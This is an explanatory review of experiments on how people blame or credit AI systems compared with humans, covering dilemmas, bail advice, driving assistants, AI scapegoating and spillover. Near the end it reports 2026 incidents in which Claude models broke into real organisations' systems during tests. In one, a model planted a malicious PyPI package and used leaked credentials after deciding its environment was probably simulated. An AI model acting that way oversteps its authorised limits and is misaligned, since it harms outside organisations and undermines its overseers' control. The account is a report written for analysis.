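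The evidence for this split is weak, however. All four ratings were less favorable to the AI, and the 4.5-point gap in wrongness has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be zero or as large as the gap in blame. When the researchers showed 236 other students both the trolley dilemma and a second dilemma, the gap in blame for the trolley dilemma shrank from 12 points to about 4, but this time the students rated the AI's choice clearly less permissible than the person's (50 against 59).

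The second dilemma was the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. In a separate experiment, 194 students judged pushing less acceptable than doing nothing on all four ratings, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI did it. The researchers suggest that the violence of the push provokes a strong emotion and leaves people with little attention for who is pushing. They call this speculation because they didn't measure the students' emotions.

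Other researchers report that people want different choices from robots and humans. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one person to save them, but blamed a human more for the sacrifice. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not find this reversal. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated an earlier version of the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance.

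People don't want robots to consider only the number of lives saved, even if they expect robots to save lives more readily than humans do. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a report of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. The choice people expect also depends on the setting. When a drone pilot could either launch a strike that might kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack, people blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching the strike, but blamed an AI about equally for either choice. Stuart and Kneer quote the drone researchers' suggestion that people may not accept the same moral justifications from robots as from humans.

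### What a blame rating measures

A participant who rates a robot's blame at 5 out of 7 may mean that the robot deserves reproach, that it caused the harm, or that someone should fix it.

Blaming a robot must mean more than saying it caused the harm. The fertilizer pollutes the water in the same way whether or not the robot knows, but people blamed the robot much more when it knew. Causation and blame are still hard to separate. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about an AI that lost money by choosing a harmful way to reach the harmless goal a user had given it. They rated the AI higher than the user for causing the loss, for blame and for being able to foresee the loss (68 against 38). Because these ratings all moved together, the blame rating may reflect a general impression of whose doing it was.

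Participants in the fertilizer experiment were asked how much blame Jarvis "deserves", so they may have been judging desert. To find out how literally participants meant what they said about the robot's mind, Stuart and Kneer asked them to rate four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, was aware, or had information that the water would be polluted. People who were speaking loosely should have preferred the last statement, or the one in quotation marks, for the robot. They didn't, and Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that people really attribute knowledge to robots. But ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks correlated at 0.97 across all participants. Most people probably didn't notice the distinction or didn't care about it, in which case the test couldn't have detected loose talk.

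Average ratings can also hide disagreement about whether it makes sense to blame an AI at all. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, cited by Stuart and Kneer, about 60 to 70 percent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent. The others may give a robot the lowest blame rating because they think it is innocent, or because they think a robot can't be blamed for anything.

People usually resent those they think deserve blame, so emotional reactions are also evidence of blame. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) compared 250 people's reactions to minor and serious errors by a human or an AI. Human errors provoked stronger negative emotions at both levels of severity. The difference was clearest among people who saw AI as having less experience than humans, and it faded among those who saw AI as having more. Perceived agency made no significant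 difference. Together with the results on planning, this suggests that people may condemn a machine because it can plan, but not resent it as they would a person. However, the two studies used different tasks, and neither measured both condemnation and resentment.

Participants in these experiments had no way to answer "it should be repaired", so some may have used the blame scale to express that view. A researcher could test this by telling half the participants, before they rate blame, that engineers have fixed the fault in the flood software, or that the meteorologist has retrained. This news should remove most of the blame if blame is a demand for repair, but change little if it is a judgment of what the forecaster deserves for the earlier error. Demands for compensation would need a separate question, because people can blame a robot and still expect its owner to pay.

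### Can a machine deserve blame?

Many philosophers think it makes no sense to blame a machine. As Stuart and Kneer explain the argument, only an agent that can act competently in moral matters can deserve blame. A traffic jam can make someone late, but it doesn't wrong her. On all the main theories, blame seems to require something a machine lacks. In one, blaming someone means judging that they showed ill will; in another, feeling resentment or indignation towards them; and in a third, sending a message meant to make them feel sorry. A flood-warning program that makes a wrong forecast has no ill will towards the town and cannot feel sorry, so resentment towards it is misplaced.

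If the machine is blameless, there may be cases where nobody deserves blame. The owner of an AI system may not have intended the harm, foreseen it or been able to prevent it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Leveringhaus, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, replies that an owner who knowingly takes the risk of using such a system is responsible for what it does. That would close many gaps, but the machine itself would still be blameless.

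Other replies challenge that premise, since people often blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. In the fertilizer experiment, people blamed the company and the employee almost equally. But a company, unlike software, consists of people who can feel guilty and change what it does. The philosopher Laukyte argues that giving companies rights meant for individuals was a mistake, and that giving those rights to machines would repeat it.

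Moral agency may also come in degrees. Children can deserve some blame before they fully understand what harm is, and the same might be true of a machine. But a child who hurts a friend can usually be brought to see why it was wrong and to care about it. Someone who wants to blame a machine would have to show that it has at least the beginnings of the same capacity.

Blaming machines makes the most sense under the theory that blame is a message. If the message is meant to change behaviour, blaming a system that learns from criticism can work whether or not the system feels sorry. A defender of the original argument can answer that this is training rather than blame, and that a dog owner who says "no" to a puppy doesn't think the puppy deserves blame.

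Stuart and Kneer argue instead that even if people are wrong to blame machines, the practice may become so common that it acquires moral and legal weight. That is a good reason to study it, but it doesn't make the blame deserved, and they accept that surveys can't settle whether it is.

Whether machines can deserve blame affects how to read the experiments. If they can't, the right blame rating for the fertilizer robot is 1 out of 7 in every version of the story. Participants who blamed it less after people fell ill would then be closer to the truth than those who blamed the lucky robot, and blaming a robot and an employee unequally for the same act would not be a sign of bias. Wrongness ratings are harder to dismiss this way. Kneer and Stuart's participants thought it was about equally wrong for all three robots to use the fertilizer, even though they blamed the simplest one much less, so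 they seem to accept that a machine can do something wrong without being to blame.

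## Credit for good outcomes

People can be blamed for a single careless moment, but they usually need to show some effort or skill to get credit. A meteorologist who skips a check can deserve full blame for a missed flood. If she passes on a software-generated flood warning without reading it and the river then floods, few people would credit her for the warning. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, argue on these grounds that using generative AI makes credit harder to earn but does not change the standard for blame.

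That argument is about the person who uses the AI. How people will treat the AI itself is harder to predict. Someone who excuses a machine because it can't mean harm might also refuse to thank it because it can't mean well, or might praise it simply for working, as people praise a good pair of boots.

### Bystanders

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Longin, Bahrami and Deroy had 746 people read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that is either switched off or active. Participants rated, from −100 to 100, how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible for the outcome. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the assistant was active.

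| | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | +47 | +137 |
| Driver | −28 | −43 |

The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. Ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

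Longin and colleagues connect this result to the inverse outcome effect, in which people blamed a robot less after harm. But participants may simply have been reasoning about causes. A warning that makes a driver brake helps prevent a crash, while a warning that doesn't work contributes little to causing one. People seem to judge human advisers similarly, since Longin and colleagues cite research in which people held them more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

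The experiment had no human adviser, such as a passenger who shouts "stop", so it can't show whether the AI label matters. In a follow-up with 194 people, an ordinary warning device replaced the AI, and participants held the device no more responsible when it was switched on than when it was off. But every participant read about a crash, so the follow-up doesn't show whether people would credit the device for preventing one.

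Earp and colleagues asked about the AI's user instead. Their 1,802 participants in four countries read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post without AI, generates it with a standard language model, or generates it with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table compares each use of AI with writing the post without it.

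| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using the standard model significantly reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries, but using the personalised model did not significantly reduce it in any of them. Some participants explained this by saying that the personalised model drew on Robin's own work. Only the British participants blamed Robin significantly more for using AI. A programming error spoiled the no-AI versions in Singapore, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one. Personalisation made little difference to blame. As one American put it, "If you publish it under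 your name, it's your responsibility." China may have been an exception.

These results fit the credit argument best in the United States and China. If a point of blame hurts Robin as much as a point of credit helps, then with a standard model Robin loses 24.7 points among Americans when the post is good and 5.5 when it is bad. That 19-point difference is nearly four standard errors. Among British participants, the losses are 18.5 and 11.4. This 7-point difference could easily be due to chance, so they may just have disapproved of using AI whatever the outcome.

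Treating a point of credit as equal to a point of blame is a strong assumption, and Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable. Robin also received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one in every condition, so blame may have had less room to rise.

### Users

People who judge their own results have a reason to favor themselves. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested whether students claim successes for themselves and blame failures on ChatGPT. The 342 students from one Chinese university answered 24 questions that involved reasoning, reading data or judging whether a claim was credible. One group worked alone, and another could discuss each question with ChatGPT. A third group also used ChatGPT, but before answering they had to write down their own reasons, what evidence supported the AI's explanation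 and what would make them reject it.

After learning whether each answer was right, students rated how far four things explained the result, from 1 to 7. Ren averaged the ratings for ability and effort into an internal score $I$, and those for AI advice and task difficulty into an external score $E$. The attribution index is

$$B = \frac{(I_{\text{right}} - E_{\text{right}}) + (E_{\text{wrong}} - I_{\text{wrong}})}{2}$$

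For example, a student whose internal and external scores average 5 and 4 after right answers, and 4 and 4.5 after wrong ones, has an index of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If she gave the same ratings after every answer, her index would be 0, even if she always gave ChatGPT most of the credit. The index therefore measures how much a student's explanations change with the result, and it can't exceed 6.

Students who used ChatGPT freely averaged 0.42, and those who had to reflect first averaged 0.21. The difference is statistically clear (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.34), but both averages are small.

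A positive index could reflect honesty rather than vanity, though. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the questions. Students who used it freely adopted 62 percent of its wrong answers, and those who reflected adopted 40 percent. That comes to about 21 and 13 percent of all questions, so the first group made more mistakes that came from ChatGPT. They also rated its advice 0.46 points higher as a cause of their wrong answers, as honest students would. Ren could separate honesty from excuse-making by comparing mistakes students made by following the advice with mistakes they made by rejecting it.

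The published figures also conflict. Students who used ChatGPT freely reportedly gave the same final answer as it did on 59 percent of questions. They followed wrong advice on 21 percent of questions, so they followed right advice on at most 38 percent. Even if they answered correctly every time they rejected wrong advice, they would have got about 51 percent right, but Ren reports 72 percent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the size of the effect is uncertain until someone corrects it. The study also had no students work with a human tutor, whom they might have blamed just as readily.

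### People the decision is about

Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of customers who learned that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application, such as one for a loan. According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2022), customers thought less well of a company when an algorithm accepted them than when an employee did. After a rejection, it mattered less who had decided. Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that companies tend to worry instead that customers will resent bad news from an algorithm.

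The researchers argue that people want to take credit for being accepted. An applicant can take an employee's "yes" as a sign that she is special, but a "yes" from an algorithm makes her feel like a number. After a rejection she wants to blame somebody else, and she can blame an algorithm as easily as an employee. In one study, everyone who applied to a country club was accepted. They liked the club about as much when an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam accepted them as when a real person called Sam did, and they liked it less when a plain robot did. Telling customers that an employee was monitoring the algorithm didn't help.

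Puntoni points out that this is slightly odd, because if people think algorithms are more objective, they should treat an algorithm's approval as better evidence that they deserve it.

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found a difference after bad news instead. In their first experiment, 177 students imagined being interns in a dispute over who deserved credit for a project. Either a manager or an AI system settled it, and the intern either won the credit and a job offer or got neither. Students then rated the decision maker's fairness from 1 to 7. After a favourable decision, they rated the AI 0.23 points lower than the manager, a difference that could be due to chance. After an unfavourable decision, they rated the AI 0.72 points higher. The asymmetry $A$ is 0.72 − (−0.23) = 0.95 points. When 421 American adults read a similar story about a bonus, the differences were −0.31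 and 0.53, and $A$ was 0.84.

In two further experiments, an employee caused a car accident, and an AI or a manager then imposed no penalty, a three-month suspension or dismissal. Participants thought the AI was fairer than the manager only when it dismissed the employee. In another experiment, which may explain this result, students who had to do five extra practice rounds thought an AI was less emotional than a research assistant, and therefore fairer.

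Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, report that customers responded better to an offer that beat their expectations when it came from a person rather than an AI. The reverse was true when an offer was worse than expected, such as a ride home at triple the price of the ride out. The researchers think customers see neither selfishness nor kindness in a machine's offer, so they feel less resentment and less gratitude. A humanlike robot got more credit for a good offer than a machinelike one, because people saw stronger intentions behind the offer.

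| | What people judged | AI compared with a person, after good news | AI compared with a person, after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalcin and colleagues | The company | Worse | Little difference |
| Garvey and colleagues | The offer and the company | Worse | Better |
| Choi and Chao | The decision maker's fairness | No clear difference | Better |

$A$ is positive in all three sets of results, meaning that an AI does better, relative to a person, when the news is bad than when it is good. The results look contradictory because they differ on whether the AI gets less credit, less resentment or both.

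Choi and Chao suggest that whether people look closely at good or bad news depends on what they have at stake. Customers applying to a club hope to gain something, so they look closely at good news, while employees fear losing what they have, so they look closely at bad news. This explanation fits a sacked driver well, but it fits the intern and the person up for a bonus less well because, like the club applicants, neither had the reward yet.

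The choice of measures may matter more, because people readily expect fairness from a machine but not warmth. In an earlier conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, Choi and Chao (2021) reported that people responded better to an AI's unfavourable decisions because they seemed fairer, and worse to its favourable decisions because the AI seemed less sociable. A study that measures only fairness could miss the second effect.

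People who accept an AI's bad news too easily may fail to challenge a wrong decision. Chao and Choi (2026) tell managers that reminding people of AI bias removes the AI's advantage, but their data suggest only that the reminder reduces that advantage. Their experiment had 1,092 participants, all refused a bonus, and the analysis compared each group's fairness score with the average of all three groups, not with the manager's group. The AI scored 0.14 points above that average and the AI with a warning about bias scored 0.01 above it, so the manager must have scored about 0.15 below it. The warning reduced the AI's lead over the manager by a little less than half, from about 0.29 points to 0.16, and with samples of this size even that reduction could be chance.

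### When an AI catches a person's mistake

Sometimes an AI's success reveals someone else's mistake. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026), 77 people played students who needed a course schedule from a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and an AI caught it, either through an automatic check or because the adviser asked it to check. All participants ended up with a valid schedule and then rated the adviser from 1 to 7.

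| | Adviser's expertise | Would use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no AI | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| No mistake, adviser asked the AI to check | 6.01 | 6.22 |
| No mistake, AI checked automatically | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| Mistake, AI checked automatically | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Mistake, adviser asked the AI to check | 4.99 | 4.69 |

Advisers lost standing for making a mistake, even though it did no harm. The AI did not clearly gain standing for catching a mistake, since trust in it was not significantly different when it had approved a correct schedule instead. With only about 15 people in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate gain.

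The adviser who asked for a check was judged most harshly, which seems unfair because asking was the careful thing to do. Kim and colleagues suggest that asking for help made the adviser look unsure. But the two advisers who made mistakes differed in rated expertise by only about one standard error, so a larger study is needed. It should include a version in which a human colleague catches the mistake, because being corrected by a colleague might be just as embarrassing, or more so.

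### Losing credit for using AI at all

People may think less of someone for using AI, even before they know how the work turned out. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it, and they were less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who used AI. Younger participants reacted more strongly. Part of the gap could be a reward for promising never to use AI, because the comparison group made that promise instead of leaving AI unmentioned.

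*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people are also less helpful to a co-worker who works with AI, because they come to see that person as dependent on it. This may be related to Robin's loss of credit with a standard model, if people take AI use as a sign of little effort. In that case, a doctor who said that the AI had learned from her own case notes might be penalised less, as Robin was with the personalised model, though none of these studies tested that.

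### Asymmetries and general discounts

The studies of people receiving decisions provide the best evidence that the difference between how people judge an AI and a human depends on the outcome, because they varied both the decision maker and the result. In these studies, a bad result hurt people's view of the AI less than their view of a human, whereas in the forecasting experiments an error seemed to reduce trust in an algorithm more than trust in a person. Both findings can be true, because a town that sees a false alarm learns something about how well the software forecasts, while an applicant who is refused a loan learns little about the quality of the bank's algorithm. She is judging how the bank treated her, and she has less to resent when the decision comes from a machine that seems to have no motives.

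Robin's loss of credit also depends on the outcome in the United States and China, if the two scales are comparable, although the label there describes the tool a person used, not the source being judged. The British results look more like a penalty of similar size after good and bad outcomes. The extra praise for the driving assistant depends strongly on the outcome, but there was no human adviser for comparison, so the label hasn't been shown to cause it. The same is true of the students' attributions. The schedule experiment mostly shows people reacting to a human mistake.

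People judge doctors less favorably for using AI even when they don't know how the patient fared. We don't yet know whether this penalty remains once they know the outcome, because patients may stop minding that their doctor used AI if they recover, and may mind much more if they don't.

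## How blame spreads to users, companies and other AIs

People can think less of a doctor just for using AI. If the AI then misses a tumour, her patients may blame her, the AI, the company that sold it or all of them at once. They can blame the company more without blaming the doctor less, because blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total.

Suppose residents rate blame from 0 to 100, and would give a mayor 60 for raising a false flood alarm on her own judgment. If she had followed an AI forecast instead, they might give the software 60 and her 0, which moves the blame, or give each 30, which shares it. They might also give each 60, which doubles the total.

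Some researchers ask participants to divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties, which can make blame appear to shift when it hasn't. In the last case, the mayor's share falls from 100 to 50 percent although nobody blames her any less. Rating each party separately avoids this problem.

### Giving the order and carrying it out

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* used separate ratings from 0 to 100. In the experiment described earlier, the AI caused harm by hacking bank accounts to make money for its user. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user decided.

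| Who decided | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Could foresee the loss: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| The AI chose both | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

When the user ordered the theft, participants rated the user higher than the AI, even though the AI carried out the theft in every version and people often see whoever is closest to the harm as its main cause. Once the AI had chosen to hack, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to the AI's rating. The user's blame hardly changed either, even though in the last version the AI went after the money on its own initiative, to gain influence.

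The researchers then swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table shows how much participants blamed an AI and a person in the same role.

| Role | Blame if an AI | Blame if a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked on orders | 47 | 87 |
| Asked only for money | 25 | 50 |
| Chose to hack, and did it | 74 | 94 |

The person received 20 to 40 points more in every role. The researchers think people see an AI as less free to refuse an order, which could explain the largest gap. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited separate groups for the original and swapped stories, and the second group was about seven years older on average. Every story ended in theft, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the label effect depends on the outcome being bad.

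A fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either skipped safety tests or ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. They gave the user lower ratings than participants who hadn't read about a developer did, especially when the user had only asked for money, but they rated the AI about the same. The developer seems to have drawn blame away from the other human but not from the AI.

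In the last experiment, the AI was split into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, this split lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28. The language model got 70 and the tool 79, so the total for all parties rose from 123 to 177. A lawyer defending such a user would do well to describe the AI as a collection of components, but the split hardly mattered when the user had ordered the theft.

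### Responsible in what sense?

"Responsible" can mean that something was your job or that it was your fault. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguished eight such meanings in two surveys of about 200 Americans each. Participants read about real defendants in Florida, including whether each one got bail and later committed another crime. An AI program or a human judge advised the judge who decided on bail in one survey, and made the decision in the other.

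Participants rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision maker from −3 to 3. Four statements concerned whether preventing new crimes (or protecting the defendant's rights) was the agent's task, whether it had the authority to do this, whether it had the skills, and whether it had a duty to see that it was done. The others concerned justifying the decision, causing the outcome, deserving blame or praise, and owing compensation.

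People thought the job belonged less to AIs than to humans, rating humans at least 0.2 points higher on all four statements about it. But they rated AIs and humans about equally for causing the outcome, for blame and for owing compensation. If preventing crime is less the AI's task, it may be more somebody else's, but the surveys had no question about whose. Lima and colleagues suggest that some participants may have expected the court or the government to pay compensation, which would help explain why participants rarely demanded it from the AI or the judge.

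Human decision makers also got more praise than AI ones, though human advisers got no more than AI advisers. Together with the equal blame, this resembles the studies of customers and employees, where an AI got less credit for good news but no more resentment for bad news.

The equal blame seems to conflict with the bank experiments, where people blamed a person more than an AI in the same role. People give more weight to intention when they judge a human, which may explain the difference. A bank robber means to steal, while a judge who releases someone who reoffends has probably made an honest mistake.

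### When the nearest human takes the blame

A person who barely controls an automated system can receive far more blame for it than her control justifies, which protects the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the auxiliary tank the operators had to judge it by stayed full. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running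 despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

The operators did make the accident worse, so the evidence has to show that people blamed them out of proportion to their control, not just that they were blamed. Newspaper headlines can't measure whether the blame was disproportionate.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) reported five experiments in which a human and a machine make the same mistake. In the basic story, a car has a main driver and a second driver who can take over, and each can be a human or a machine. In one kind of crash, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in.

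In the first study, participants rated the two drivers on 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death. When only the second driver was at fault, they rated that driver 64 points higher than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both were at fault, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

The presence of a human also lowered ratings of the machine. When machines filled both roles, participants rated them at 68. The rating fell to 57 for a machine with a human watching over it and to 53 for a machine watching over a human, although the machines did the same thing in each case. This fits Elish's idea that a nearby human protects the system, but these figures don't show whether the blame moved to the human. Not every human in these stories is a crumple zone, since a main driver who steers at a pedestrian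 has plenty of control. The best match is the person who only monitors a self-driving car, like the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

The gap was also much smaller in some of the later studies. It was 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles about the crashes, and 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read them. The 2.6-point gap, which means nearly equal blame, is probably the best guide to public opinion.

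Participants blamed the company less, as they did the car. Some rated the car and others rated the company that designed it, and because the answers were similar, Awad and Levine combined them. They worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers after crashes where the human was also at fault, and they argue for federal safety rules instead.

The car and bank experiments both suggest that if only one party does something wrong, people blame that party more, whether it is a human or a machine, and that if both do, people blame the human more.

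### The AI as scapegoat

Blame can also move from people to the machine. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center's list for its first COVID-19 vaccines included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm. If people accept such an excuse, the AI is a scapegoat, taking blame that would otherwise fall on the people who chose and supervised it.

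*It's the AI's fault, not mine* tested whether people shift blame to an AI more readily when it seems to have a mind. Participants read about an AI that had done something wrong, and for some of them the AI had a name and hobbies. In one experiment, 163 people rated each party's fault from 1 to 7, and in another, 101 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties.

| | AI, plain | AI, humanlike | Company, plain AI | Company, humanlike AI |
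|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Share of responsibility | 5.8% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 23.2% |

The humanlike AI got more blame in both experiments, but the company's share fell only in the experiment where the shares had to add up to 100 percent. In the other, where each party was rated separately, the company's fault rating rose slightly, which could be chance (p = 0.08). The experiments also used different stories, which may be part of the reason they disagree, but the difference in measures can produce this kind of result by itself. If we convert the four parties' average fault ratings into shares, counting a rating of 1 as zero, the company's share falls from 31.3 to 30.7 percent even though its rating rose.

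The evidence for the fall from 29.5 to 23.2 percent is also weak. The fall was significant (p = 0.045) only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The company still received more than twice the AI's share.

The bank story provides better evidence of scapegoating. Dividing the AI into two parts lowered the user's blame by about 22 points on a scale that didn't force a trade-off. The user benefited in that story, which didn't mention a company.

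Most participants in these experiments were bystanders who didn't need an excuse. People who do need one may assign blame differently. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people held an AI morally responsible for their own misdeeds but not for other people's. A company might blame the algorithm when its managers are under suspicion and blame the operator when its product is being questioned.

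### When one AI's failure counts against others

Blame can reach AIs that had no part in what happened. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues (2023) with over 3,000 participants. When an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people thought less of other AIs with similar jobs. A human's wrong decision did less damage to the reputation of other humans.

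Manoli and colleagues studied misconduct rather than mistakes. Some participants read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot, who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about one who installed ordinary software. In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the sabotage made participants expect worse behaviour from other assistants of the same kind and think them less deserving of moral concern. This spillover was about as large for human assistants as for chatbots.

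In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants rated "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, the sabotage lowered opinions of AIs but not of humans, although people judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human.

This difference, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard, could be partly reasonable. Participants are human and have known hundreds of people, so they learn almost nothing new about humanity from one saboteur. They know much less about AIs. The difference disappeared when the comparison was between two narrow groups, chatbot assistants and human assistants. The second experiment changed both the name and the breadth of the group, so it can't show which change mattered.

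One AI's failure is good evidence about another to the extent that they share its cause. If an AI raised a false flood alarm because of a broken gauge, the same software may work fine in the next town. A flaw in the software counts against every copy, and if the developer missed it through careless testing, its other products are suspect too.

Even models from different companies share some errors, but "AIs in general" is too broad a group for most inferences from one AI's faults to another's. It includes chess programs and spam filters, which have almost nothing in common with a dishonest chatbot.

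### Claude models in real computer systems

A set of incidents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide blame between an AI and the people around it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of the models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, and approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

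Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and revised that view. It found that the models had also behaved badly, reasoning in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and acting recklessly to finish the task.

Many of the facts support blaming the testers. They told the models there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and one fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to notice, and the earliest incident dates from January. The testers had also deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with the public models, which is normal in such tests but makes it more important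 to isolate them from the internet.

Other facts support blaming the models, above all Claude Mythos 5. It planned to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. It wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. To open an account, it looked for phone numbers and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a security company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1 percent as real during the incident.

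Claude Opus 4.7 has a different excuse. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost always without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with changes, which helps to show what the testers could have prevented.

| Model and change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, reminded of its limits just before acting | Stopped in 90% of replays |
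| Mythos 5, reminded three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5, given more signs that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5, told outright that the server was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| An internal research model, allowed to end a broken task | Gave up every time, within four turns of finding its target gone |

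The testers could have provided clear limits and a way to quit, which would probably have prevented much of the harm. But a person who was careful with other people's computers wouldn't need a reminder every three turns. The testers' failure let the models reach real systems, where the models then acted carelessly. One failure doesn't excuse the other, so a fair judge could give both the testers and the models high blame ratings.

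The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that makes it harder to blame everything on the open connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic has an interest in where the blame falls. Blaming the test setup makes the company look careless but protects the product it sells, while blaming the model does the reverse. Its July account mostly protected the product. The company says it rushed to disclose the incidents and relied too much on what the models had written about their beliefs. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records and its staff for an investigation.

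The incidents also show how far one copy's behaviour counts for or against others. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so the attack wasn't a fluke of one run. But all four shared the same faulty test, which makes them weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Good behaviour in a single run can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic gave the internal research model credit for stopping once it realised that a target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so its good conduct had been partly luck. Nobody could have established this about a person, because a person's decision can't be run again.

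Newer models from the same company provide related but weaker evidence. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Other companies' models can be judged from their own behaviour rather than Claude's. Nine days before the July report, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

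## Whether reviewers correct wrong outputs labelled as AI

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often promise that a person will check its work. The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, calls this the standard reassurance about AI. She and two other researchers tested it on schoolteachers. When a mark was too low, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a colleague had.

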